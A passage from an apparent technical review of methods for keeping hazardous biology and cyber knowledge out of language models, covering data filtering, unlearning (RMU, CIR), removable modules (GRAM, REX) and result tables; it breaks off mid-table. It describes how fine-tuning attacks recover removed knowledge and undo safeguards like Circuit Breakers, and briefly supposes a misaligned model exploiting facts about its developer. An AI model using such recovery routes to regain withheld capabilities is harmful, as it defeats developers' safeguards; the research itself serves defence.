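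Open-ended questions separated the two methods more clearly. The models answered health questions that people often type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made correct answers ten to twenty times rarer (Rathi and Radford give both figures), while document filtering had a milder effect. A model can therefore score near chance on a medical exam and still give some correct medical answers. The filtered models could also make basic mistakes, such as writing that a cold occurs below a certain temperature when asked how to tell a cold from Covid.

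Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. The loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. That last gap is much smaller than the more than sixfold gap Shilov and colleagues found when they removed biology. The two experiments differ in model size, text and fine-tuning mixture, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

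A model without knowledge of a subject might also fail to recognize questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model declined new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered models learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a blanket refusal. But these models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes two subfields this way may not be able to give the model a different policy for each.

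### Hazardous biology in a larger model

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered for the hazard itself, or at least the proxy for it that WMDP measures, and their models were almost four times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest. Their blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms. They included a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in a labeled set of papers were in papers on the topics of concern. This excluded vocabulary common to all of biology. They trained the classifier that rechecks flagged documents on about 198,000 examples, including harmless general biology papers, so that it would learn to separate the subfield from its neighbors.

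The blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant documents in the team's tests. Its precision was 58% on a test set drawn from the WMDP collections and their rewritten versions. Precision fell to 44% when the team added web pages labeled by a language model, which means that more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. The team did not measure either filter on the real training text because labeling enough of it would have been too difficult. In the last phase of training, they replaced the discarded documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the text roughly constant.

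The unfiltered model and the four filtered ones had the following scores, in percent:

| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the last phase | Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
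| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The multiple-choice column covers 868 WMDP biology questions. The team dropped another 405 because three other language models could all pick the right answer without the question. In the completion test, the prompt leaves out the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

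All four filters brought the completion score down to about chance, but the multiple-choice score fell only about halfway to chance or less. O'Brien and colleagues think models may learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which could explain some of the remaining score. General ability hardly changed. Adding the classifier to the blocklist in the last phase nearly halved the share of documents discarded in that phase, but removed about as much knowledge from the model. Much of what the blocklist alone discarded was therefore probably harmless, although differences of one or two points between single models may be chance.

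These scores can't establish how much the model still knows about the fields closest to the hazardous one. The team tested harmless biology at the high-school and college level, and left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap heavily with WMDP. The test would therefore miss a loss of knowledge in ordinary virology, whose students are most likely to notice the filter.

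### Further training and information in the prompt

The team tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the topics of concern, but the models still had less of it than the unfiltered one. The team found them more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the method that diverts a model's hidden states on unwanted requests.

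O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be data, because truly hazardous text might be even harder to collect than the costly WMDP materials.

Filtering offered no protection when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so a filtered model connected to a search engine could work with material it never learned. Circuit Breakers prevented models from using the abstracts and combined well with filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract at the same time.

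How much this matters depends on who has the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to the same search engine could read the material directly, so the model adds less. A company that keeps its weights private may even find the weakness useful, because it could give vetted scientists a database of the missing material and deny it to everyone else. But the filter removes only knowledge stored in the model. It leaves the general scientific ability needed to understand a new paper, because a developer who removes a subfield wants to keep that ability.

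### A narrower filter at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues looked for harmful information about weapons rather than the vocabulary of a field, so their target is at the narrow end of this level. At the setting they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing scores 25%, so this 2.9-point drop is a 33% reduction in the model's advantage over chance. The drop is too large to be noise, but the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology questions, general knowledge, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly.

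Some versions of the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the comparable advantage on multiple-choice questions, while Anthropic's removed a third. This fits the idea that a narrower target leaves more dangerous knowledge behind, but it is weak evidence because the two teams used different models and question sets, and Anthropic's target also included chemical and nuclear weapons.

### Where a subfield ends

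The main objection to removing knowledge at this level is that subfields have no clear boundaries. Virology overlaps with immunology and vaccine research, and the same paragraph can be useful in all three. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of unacceptable knowledge leaves gray areas that people can exploit. They did not try to resolve this, and instead used performance on WMDP as their target.

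Even the version of the filter with the classifier wrongly discarded a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Most of the discarded pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also looked harmless. Losing one such page does a model little harm, but these errors suggest that the filter was responding to the topic of disease more than to any hazard.

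A subfield has no sharp boundary, so a developer who filters with a classifier has to choose one. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer discards texts that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 and discarded any document with a passage that scored higher. This removed 4.96% of the documents in the last phase of training. The same classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%, so the lower threshold more than doubled the number of documents treated as part of the subfield.

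Chen and colleagues also use the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. Choosing the classifier was harder than they expected. The candidate that did best on test documents was a large model instructed to apply a written definition of harm. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Yet when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A written definition may also miss distinctions that a classifier can learn from labeled examples.

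Rathi and Radford measured how mislabeled text affects filtering by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on about 11% of tokens. Raising the error rate slightly from there made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, where every classifier discarded exactly 20% of the tokens, the more accurate ones made better filters. A vague boundary therefore makes filtering less effective if it leads to wrong labels.

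They also found that lowering the filter's threshold, and so accepting more false alarms, is a partial remedy. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the surrounding material, but a large enough model can relearn the surrounding material from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as model size increased. At any fixed size, however, stricter filters made the models worse at everything. In effect, the developer handles an uncertain boundary by removing more around it, which moves closer to removing the whole domain.

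Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers were only slightly worse when trained on coarse labels, with every token in a sentence or document given the same label. Token classifiers could also become more accurate than a weaker classifier whose labels they were trained on, which document classifiers could not do. This is encouraging for hazardous subfields, where expert labels are scarce. But medicine is an unusually well-documented subject with ready-made exams, and the labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A frontier developer would not have a far more capable model to provide labels.

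More accurate labels would still identify only what a text is about, which can differ from what it enables a model to do. The classifiers detect medical knowledge, but some passages that contain none may still improve a model's medical ability. For this reason, Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument, and they consider it especially hard to get right for information with both harmful and peaceful uses. Casper and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example. Because the skills for attacking and defending a system are so closely connected, they consider it an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

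## The case for removing specific facts

Much of what a subfield filter discards is ordinary science. If only a small part of virology makes an attack easier, a developer could delete that part and leave students, doctors and vaccine researchers with everything else. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) proposed that experts identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death and that developers leave them out of the training data. Their preliminary assessment was that withholding less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. They did not explain how they reached that figure.

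A publication is still a coarse unit to remove, because it contains many harmless statements. Unlearning lets a developer target a single statement. One technical argument for doing so is that broad unlearning fails because it damages knowledge that harmless text also relies on, which later training on harmless text then repairs. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument.

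### Why broad unlearning is easy to undo

Sondej and Yang distinguish general representations, which occur in many different texts, from representations specific to one fact. (A representation is a pattern in the numbers that pass between parts of a model.) They argue that ordinary unlearning mostly disrupts the general ones. Other biology text uses the same general representations, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model on it repairs them. The "unlearned" facts then return, even if the attacker's text never mentions those facts. This could explain how Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered unlearned facts by training on independent ones.

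To test the idea, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times on cybersecurity questions and then attacked every resulting model with the same fine-tuning. For each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning restored accuracy to that level at most, so the forgetting before that point lasted, while later forgetting was usually reversible. This fits their explanation, but they chose 0.1% by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which the pattern held. All 50 runs also used variants of their own method on a single model.

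### Paris and Madrid

A harmless example is the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." A developer wants to remove only the fact, but a model could also become less likely to answer "Paris" because it has lost the meaning of "capital" or because it no longer predicts an answer after "is."

Sondej and Yang computed the weight changes that would unlearn this sentence in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and compared them with the changes that would unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid." Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common:

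$$\cos(g_P, g_M) = \frac{g_P \cdot g_M}{\|g_P\|\,\|g_M\|} = 0.84$$

Here $g_P$ and $g_M$ are the gradients for the Paris and Madrid facts. A small unlearning step of size $\eta$ along $g_P$ raises the model's loss on the Paris fact by about $\eta\,\|g_P\|^2$ and its loss on the Madrid fact by about $\eta\, g_P \cdot g_M$. If the two gradients are about equally long, the step therefore raises the loss on the Madrid fact 84% as much as the loss on the Paris fact.

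That figure describes only the first step of unlearning, and the damage over a full run could be larger or smaller. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) make clear in *RepSelect*, a successor to the 2025 paper, that nobody unlearned Paris and then asked the model about Madrid. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), an earlier forum post about the same line of work, gave a figure of about 75% for Italy and Rome. It suggested that the model was mostly forgetting what the English word "capital" means in that context.

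The 2025 paper gives the overlap for other sentences too:

| Sentence compared with "The capital of France is Paris" | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

The Madrid sentence overlaps with the Paris sentence far more than the Paris sentence does with its Portuguese translation. The two English sentences differ only in their place names, so shared wording seems to account for some of the 84%.

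Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a similar effect of wording. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tried to restore some of those ten names with harmless fine-tuning. Questions about other authors' names, phrased like the removed questions, restored the names much more readily than different questions about the unlearned authors did. Rewriting the forget set in varied sentence structures before unlearning greatly reduced this relearning. If wording explains much of the Paris–Madrid overlap, a developer could avoid some of the damage by varying the wording of the forget set.

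### How the method separates general from specific

Sondej and Yang first tried the simpler approach of blocking changes to any individual weight that seemed likely to harm a control fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy. The remaining damage to the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the forgetting that carried over to a paraphrase of the Paris fact. When they instead blocked changes to whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, the figure fell to 5%.

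Rows and columns work better because of how training computes a weight change. For one weight matrix, the change is a sum over tokens $t$:

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

The vector $a_t$ holds the activations, which are the numbers entering that part of the model, and $g_t$ is the gradient that arrives at that part's output during training. If $a_t$ consists mostly of patterns that many sentences share, the weight change will affect all those sentences.

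Their final method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), removes the shared patterns from both vectors before multiplying them. It applies to the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately and where the researchers believe most factual knowledge resides. For each module, CIR collects the activations over the forget set and computes their mean and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. It then subtracts whatever lies along those directions:

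$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is the mean scaled to length one, and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the top $k$ components. The method processes the gradients the same way, using $k = 24$ for activations and $k = 36$ for gradients. It uses only what remains to change the weights.

CIR also needs a loss that says what to unlearn. Sondej and Yang compare each module's current output $o$ with its original output $o_{\text{orig}}$ on the same forget-set text:

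$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\max(0,\; o \cdot o_{\text{orig}})}{\bar{n}^2}$$

The constant $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero once the new output no longer points even partly in the original direction. A second loss limits changes on the retain set.

CIR uses frequency to judge which representations are harmless, because it has no independent way to tell. It assumes that whatever many texts share is probably irrelevant to any one fact. Sondej and Yang measured frequency on the forget set, so "general" in practice means common among the facts to be removed. If those facts were about cells, the method would tend to spare the concept of a cell and delete the details that distinguish one fact from another.

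*RepSelect* supports this reading. On the biology questions, the most prominent directions correspond to common English words and broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks." These directions vary about four times as much in the forget set as in ordinary biology text, so they seem to represent the subject of the forget set as well as general language. The method is designed to leave that subject in place.

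### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. GPT-4.1 wrote three short sentences about each fact for the forget set. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the facts for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other 20%. They compared CIR with Circuit Breakers and with Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

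After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best competing method's on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. The paper also reports 30 times less disruption to general performance, but this follows largely from the setup. The researchers stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed the competing methods a 3% rise because none of them lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point within the 0.1% limit.

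The large multiples are also unstable, because each is a ratio to the small reduction the competing method achieved. An earlier abstract of the same paper gave 30 times for biology and only 6 times for cybersecurity. The absolute scores are easier to interpret. When CIR ran without retain-set training, accuracy after the attack was still 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Retain-set training improved these results, and the researchers describe the biology result as close to ideal.

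Sondej and colleagues later made a fairer comparison, in which every method had the same disruption limit. Their revised method weakens the common directions instead of deleting them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of the correct biology answer was 3.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 14.8% for the best competing method and 16.8% for a model that had unlearned nothing. It also did best on two other models and on all five datasets, with a reduction 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's. They report that MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original model's at this limit. With a limit 30 times as loose, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 71% to 49%.

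In a comment on the 2025 forum post, Fabien Roger expected adding random noise throughout the weights to be more promising for high-stakes uses, where a developer can't predict the attack. The 2026 paper partly addresses this concern. An attacker who knew how the method worked and targeted the directions it had edited recovered less of the removed knowledge than one who fine-tuned normally. The tests covered only two models and two datasets, and an attacker might still find a better strategy.

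### Roger's case for removing information

Fabien Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues that unlearning should remove information from a model's weights, a stricter goal than most unlearning research had pursued. Earlier methods aimed to make information hard to extract, for example by resisting jailbreaks, but left it in the model. None of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested came close to removing it, and Roger judged them to be more like refusal training.

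Roger suggested several ways to do better. A developer could filter the training data, or train the model on false versions of dangerous facts until it can't distinguish the true versions from the false ones. The simplest form of this training failed in tests. Roger also worried that users would receive the false information and that people could compile lists of the false facts. Finally, Roger hoped researchers would learn enough about how training stores information to reverse the process.

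The argument supports removing information thoroughly, but Roger does not insist on keeping the removal narrow. The candidates for removal include all of biology, "and in particular virology," and facts about the AI company's own situation that a misaligned model could exploit. Roger selects them by how hard they would be to rediscover from scratch. That test could also justify removing only a short list of facts, because a model can't easily deduce the result of a long laboratory experiment. Roger would remove information that is easier to work out, such as known types of software vulnerability, only if the model's written reasoning were also monitored.

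Facts are often easiest to test, but Roger thinks the same approach can also remove the information behind most skills. For example, writing a recursive function (one that calls itself) in Python requires knowing Python's syntax and certain patterns. A model that lost both would lose the skill, unless it could reinvent them.

One commenter wondered whether even perfect removal would last. Cutting every fact about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a "giant HP-shaped hole," which a little fine-tuning on related text could then fill. Roger replied that such a hole would be unsafe, because an attacker or a misaligned model might use its shape to recover the missing facts. This is a particular concern for narrow removal, which deliberately keeps the surrounding knowledge.

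### Making the list

The results for CIR seem to conflict with those for filtering, where a narrower target appeared to leave more dangerous knowledge behind, but the tests were different. Chen and colleagues tested their filtered models on hazardous questions in general, while Sondej and Yang tested CIR only on facts from the forget list. The attacker trained on some of those facts and the test used others, but the model had unlearned all of them. The experiment therefore didn't test whether CIR removes dangerous facts that aren't on the list. Since CIR spares Madrid when it removes Paris, it would probably spare those facts too.

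The later paper does not close this gap for hazardous knowledge. Sondej and colleagues found that unlearning examples of an unwanted tendency, such as flattering users, carried over to new examples, but separate examples of flattery have more in common than separate facts do.

Sondej and Yang acknowledge that making models safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning "orders of magnitude more facts" than they tried. The computing time would probably be manageable. CIR took 2.24 seconds per biology fact on a single GPU, so 100,000 facts would take about 62 hours if the method still worked at that scale. Writing the list of facts would be harder, and they expect it to require a great deal of expert work. Existing forget sets consist mostly of harmless text, and the researchers found that cutting unnecessary text from theirs greatly reduced the damage. The weak overlap between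 languages also suggests that a developer would need to unlearn each fact in several languages.

A complete list would itself be dangerous, because it would gather in short, clear sentences the information an attacker most needs. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions from WMDP for a similar reason. Sondej and Yang propose that specialized organizations coordinate the creation and use of such lists. That could limit access, but it would also make it harder for outside researchers to check what a developer had removed. Neither paper offers a way to tell when a list is complete.

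### Facts that appear later

Papers published after a model is trained add nothing to it, but scientists may discover that a fact it already contains is dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add the fact to its removal list and make the model unlearn it in seconds. It can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and advocates of narrow removal have no answer for that case. Broader removal might have covered the fact before anyone recognized the danger.

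New findings can also reach a model through its prompt, and filtering offered no protection against this either. Roger accepts this limit, acknowledges that a model may rediscover removed facts, and recommends other safeguards such as monitoring. Roger expects rediscovery to become a larger problem as models improve and does not think removal would contain a radically superintelligent system.

Policymakers face a similar problem with biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping almost all other data open. It also calls on governments to regularly reassess and refine the restrictions. Regular reassessment would also suit a list of facts for unlearning, as long as the developer still controls the model.

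### Skills that may not reduce to facts

Even a complete and current list of facts might miss what makes a model useful to an attacker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited biology training can match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks when they use language models. It attributes this to "cognitive and procedural expertise" that people can now get from a general-purpose model. The study did not remove any facts, so it can't show how much of this help would remain after removing specific ones. But guiding a beginner through a task and correcting mistakes seems to require more than recalling isolated facts.

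The CIR experiments provide little evidence about this because they didn't test skills. Sondej and Yang started with a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed the skill-based questions, then kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. These choices made it easier to measure whether the model had forgotten a fact, but they also mean that the strongest results for narrow unlearning come from the material best suited to it.

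CIR may be poorly suited to removing skills. It protects whatever the texts in the forget set have in common, which could include a skill that many dangerous tasks share. Sondej and Yang raise this problem for tendencies such as deceptiveness, where the harmful representations are often common, and say that choosing what to protect will need a more elaborate approach. In the later paper, harmful responses about animals showed only about a 13% reduction that survived fine-tuning, compared with 77% for biology facts on Llama-3.1-8B. Tendencies are different from skills, but the gap suggests that CIR works best on knowledge that comes in separate pieces.

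Roger replies that skills depend on information too, so a developer can remove them by removing that information. A commenter on the post was less sure that facts and skills would behave alike, because research on the inner workings of models suggests that they store arbitrary facts and learned skills differently. The Python example also shows how broad the removal can become, since removing a programming language's syntax and common patterns would affect everyone who writes code in it. Roger concedes that removal can't separate permitted from forbidden uses of the same knowledge. A model that can help students with cybersecurity exercises keeps knowledge that criminals can use, however carefully the developer chooses which facts to remove.

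## The case for separating knowledge instead of erasing it

Cybersecurity students and criminals need much of the same knowledge. Some critics of unlearning conclude that developers cannot remove only the dangerous knowledge, whether they target a domain, a subfield or a list of facts. These critics argue that most capabilities have both good and bad uses, and that models can rebuild removed knowledge from the harmless pieces they keep. If both claims are right, erasure will always remove too much useful knowledge, leave too much dangerous knowledge, or do both. The alternative is to keep the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can detach. Vetted users then get the full model, and everyone else gets the model without that part.

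### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Doctors treat patients with knowledge that someone could also use to hurt them. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that the safety of such knowledge depends on context. Security professionals, for example, need detailed information about software vulnerabilities, but attackers could use the same information. Removing it could also make a model less safe, because a model that doesn't understand vulnerabilities may fail to notice or avoid them.

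Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks by difficulty. The easiest is removing the effect of particular training documents. General knowledge is harder to remove because many documents contribute to it. The hardest targets are knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts and abilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills. Much of what developers want to remove for safety is at the hard end of this scale. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) likewise treats it as only an assumption that developers can single out a topic such as synthetic biology or chemistry for removal.

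The claim about good and bad uses is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that removing knowledge does much harm, because some knowledge is useful to few people. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) used Anthropic's published usage data to estimate that requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect 0.85% of queries. A general chatbot without that knowledge would therefore disappoint few users, but they would include vaccine researchers, for whom the model might be especially valuable.

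### Rebuilding what is missing

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that whales breathe air (C), but the model still knows that whales are mammals (A) and that mammals breathe air (B):

$$A \land B \Rightarrow C$$

If the model can reason, deleting C achieves little because it can infer C from A and B. The developer could delete A or B as well, but other answers depend on those facts. Weakening the model's overall reasoning would ruin the model. The remaining option is to train it to reason normally about everything except this pair of facts. But neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and a rule with one exception is more complicated than the rule alone. The training would probably either create a superficial block that a rephrased question gets around or damage the model's reasoning about other animals.

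The problem is greater for abilities than for facts. Barez and colleagues write that an ability depends on many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, so a harmful ability can emerge from pieces that are harmless on their own. A model that has unlearned security exploits might reconstruct one from basic programming concepts, and testing for the deleted facts would not reveal this. They want evaluators to check directly for this kind of reconstruction, but their paper is a survey and does not measure how often models succeed at it.

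How much this matters depends on how far the missing knowledge is from what remains. If rebuilding it takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, a two-step reconstruction works 81% of the time and a twenty-step one only 12% of the time. Removal could therefore still protect against long reconstructions. But this protection shrinks as models improve, since at $p = 0.99$ the twenty-step reconstruction works 82% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a model may be able to check its work. Roger's criterion for choosing facts implies that experimental results should be the last that models become able to reconstruct.

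Some knowledge is largely exempt from both objections. A private person's home address doesn't follow from anything else a model knows, and few users have a legitimate need for it. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the exact data to remove. Rare facts and small clusters of facts with few links to other knowledge are good candidates for the same reason. The objections are strongest for skills and well-connected science, which also raise most of the concern about misuse. Removing them can still make misuse harder, but a developer has to accept some leakage or some loss to legitimate users.

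### Giving different people different models

Barez and colleagues conclude that knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses requires access control, which means deciding who may use it. Wybitul proposes a system for this. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question about how antibodies recognize a virus, and the wording doesn't show who is asking. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a request the model would refuse into several ordinary-looking questions.

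Under the proposal, domain experts would help the model's provider sort sensitive topics into categories and choose a form of verification for each. An identity check, which costs less than two dollars per user, might be enough for moderately sensitive topics. The most sensitive topics might require an existing biosafety certificate. The system would refuse questions in a category until the user had completed the required verification.

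The provider could enforce these rules with a separate program that screens the model's answers, but such programs are often less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference. Training a separate model for each level of access would be more secure, because the forbidden knowledge would be absent, but a provider might need dozens of models. Wybitul therefore suggests one model with a module for each category. An attacker who tried to avoid detection by keeping a module inactive would also lose the knowledge inside it. This part of the proposal was entirely theoretical.

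### Many filtered models from one training run

Roland and colleagues have since built a model with removable modules. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the MLP in every layer. The output of this part of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core MLP, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is in use and 0 otherwise, and the core is always in use.

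When the training text is about virology, the model uses both the core and the virology module to predict it. The module always learns from this text, but in the main experiment the core learned from it only half the time. Training the core on more of the virology text would make the model better at virology, but more of that knowledge would remain after the module is removed. The core always learns from ordinary text, and a randomly chosen module is active a fifth of the time so that the core learns to work with or without one.

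The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, about 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of the four sensitive subjects. One training run produced five versions of the model, which performed about the same as five separately filtered models on the subjects they kept and those they lacked. Training the filtered models took five times as much compute. The four modules can be turned on or off in sixteen combinations, and turning on all four did not make the model worse at virology, even though it had never trained with all four on.

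Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that receives a model with advanced virology knowledge, while other customers receive a version without it. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production models and is not sure it ever will.

GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the team hid the labels on half the training data, the filtered models learned from the unlabeled sensitive text as if it were harmless, and ended up predicting the supposedly removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training. For GRAM with its modules removed, the figure was 60%. Shilov and colleagues found a similar advantage with selective gradient masking. This tolerance for missing labels could help with subfields such as virology, whose boundaries are hard to label. But the GRAM team hid labels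 at random, whereas a real classifier would probably make most of its mistakes near the boundary. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among their open questions.

A simpler design did almost as well in the main experiment. It trains a model only on harmless text, then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. But performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once, and the adapters had no advantage over filtering when labels were missing.

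The gap between an ordinary model and a GRAM model without its modules widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, and don't yet know how the later training that turns such a model into an assistant would affect the separation.

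### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to be part of a model's design from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) that works on a model that is already trained, provided it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The experts don't necessarily correspond to subjects a person would recognize.

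The team tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which all have downloadable weights. The first two have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30 layers. In all three, the router picks eight experts per token. For each model, the team removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge in separate experiments. They used the text collections that accompany WMDP as the forget set and educational web pages as general text.

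REX begins by finding the experts that the hazardous text uses more than other text does. For each expert $i$, it compares how often the router picks that expert on the two kinds of text:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}}$$

In every layer, the method copies the eight experts with the largest difference and adds the copies as new experts. It keeps the originals but scales down their weights by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the experiment. Setting them to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability.

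The next stage trains the enlarged model on both hazardous and general text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. On general text, the method blocks the new experts, so the model uses only the original ones. Because the original experts get no further training on hazardous text, their hazardous knowledge fades. In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, the team also froze the new experts. In those experiments, "relocation" meant copying the knowledge, directing hazardous text to the copies and letting the original experts partly forget that knowledge.

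The router has to learn which text belongs with the new experts. If $\bar{z}$ is the average share of the router's weight that goes to them, training adds the penalty

$$\text{hazardous text: } \lambda_h\,[\tau_h - \bar{z}]_+ \qquad\qquad \text{general text: } \lambda_s\,[\bar{z} - \tau_s]_+$$

The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ set negative values to zero, and the constants $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_s$ control the penalty's strength. For Qwen3.5, $\tau_h$ was 0.75 and $\tau_s$ was 0.02, so the penalty applied whenever the new experts handled less than 75% of the hazardous text or more than 2% of the general text, measured by weight. Another penalty discouraged the router from picking the new experts for general text at all. On hazardous biology text, the new experts' share rose from 17–27% before this training to 65–76% after it. On cybersecurity, where the forget set was much smaller, their share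 reached only 35–47%.

The developer then saves a copy of the new experts and deletes them from the model, and lightly applies RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from the remaining weights. For any further training, the developer puts the experts back, trains the whole model and deletes them again before publishing it. Authorized users get the version with the experts.

### What REX achieved

The table shows WMDP accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns give the scores after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, for REX and for a model that unlearned the same material with RMU alone.

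| Model and subject | Original | REX with experts | REX without experts | REX without experts, after training | RMU, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
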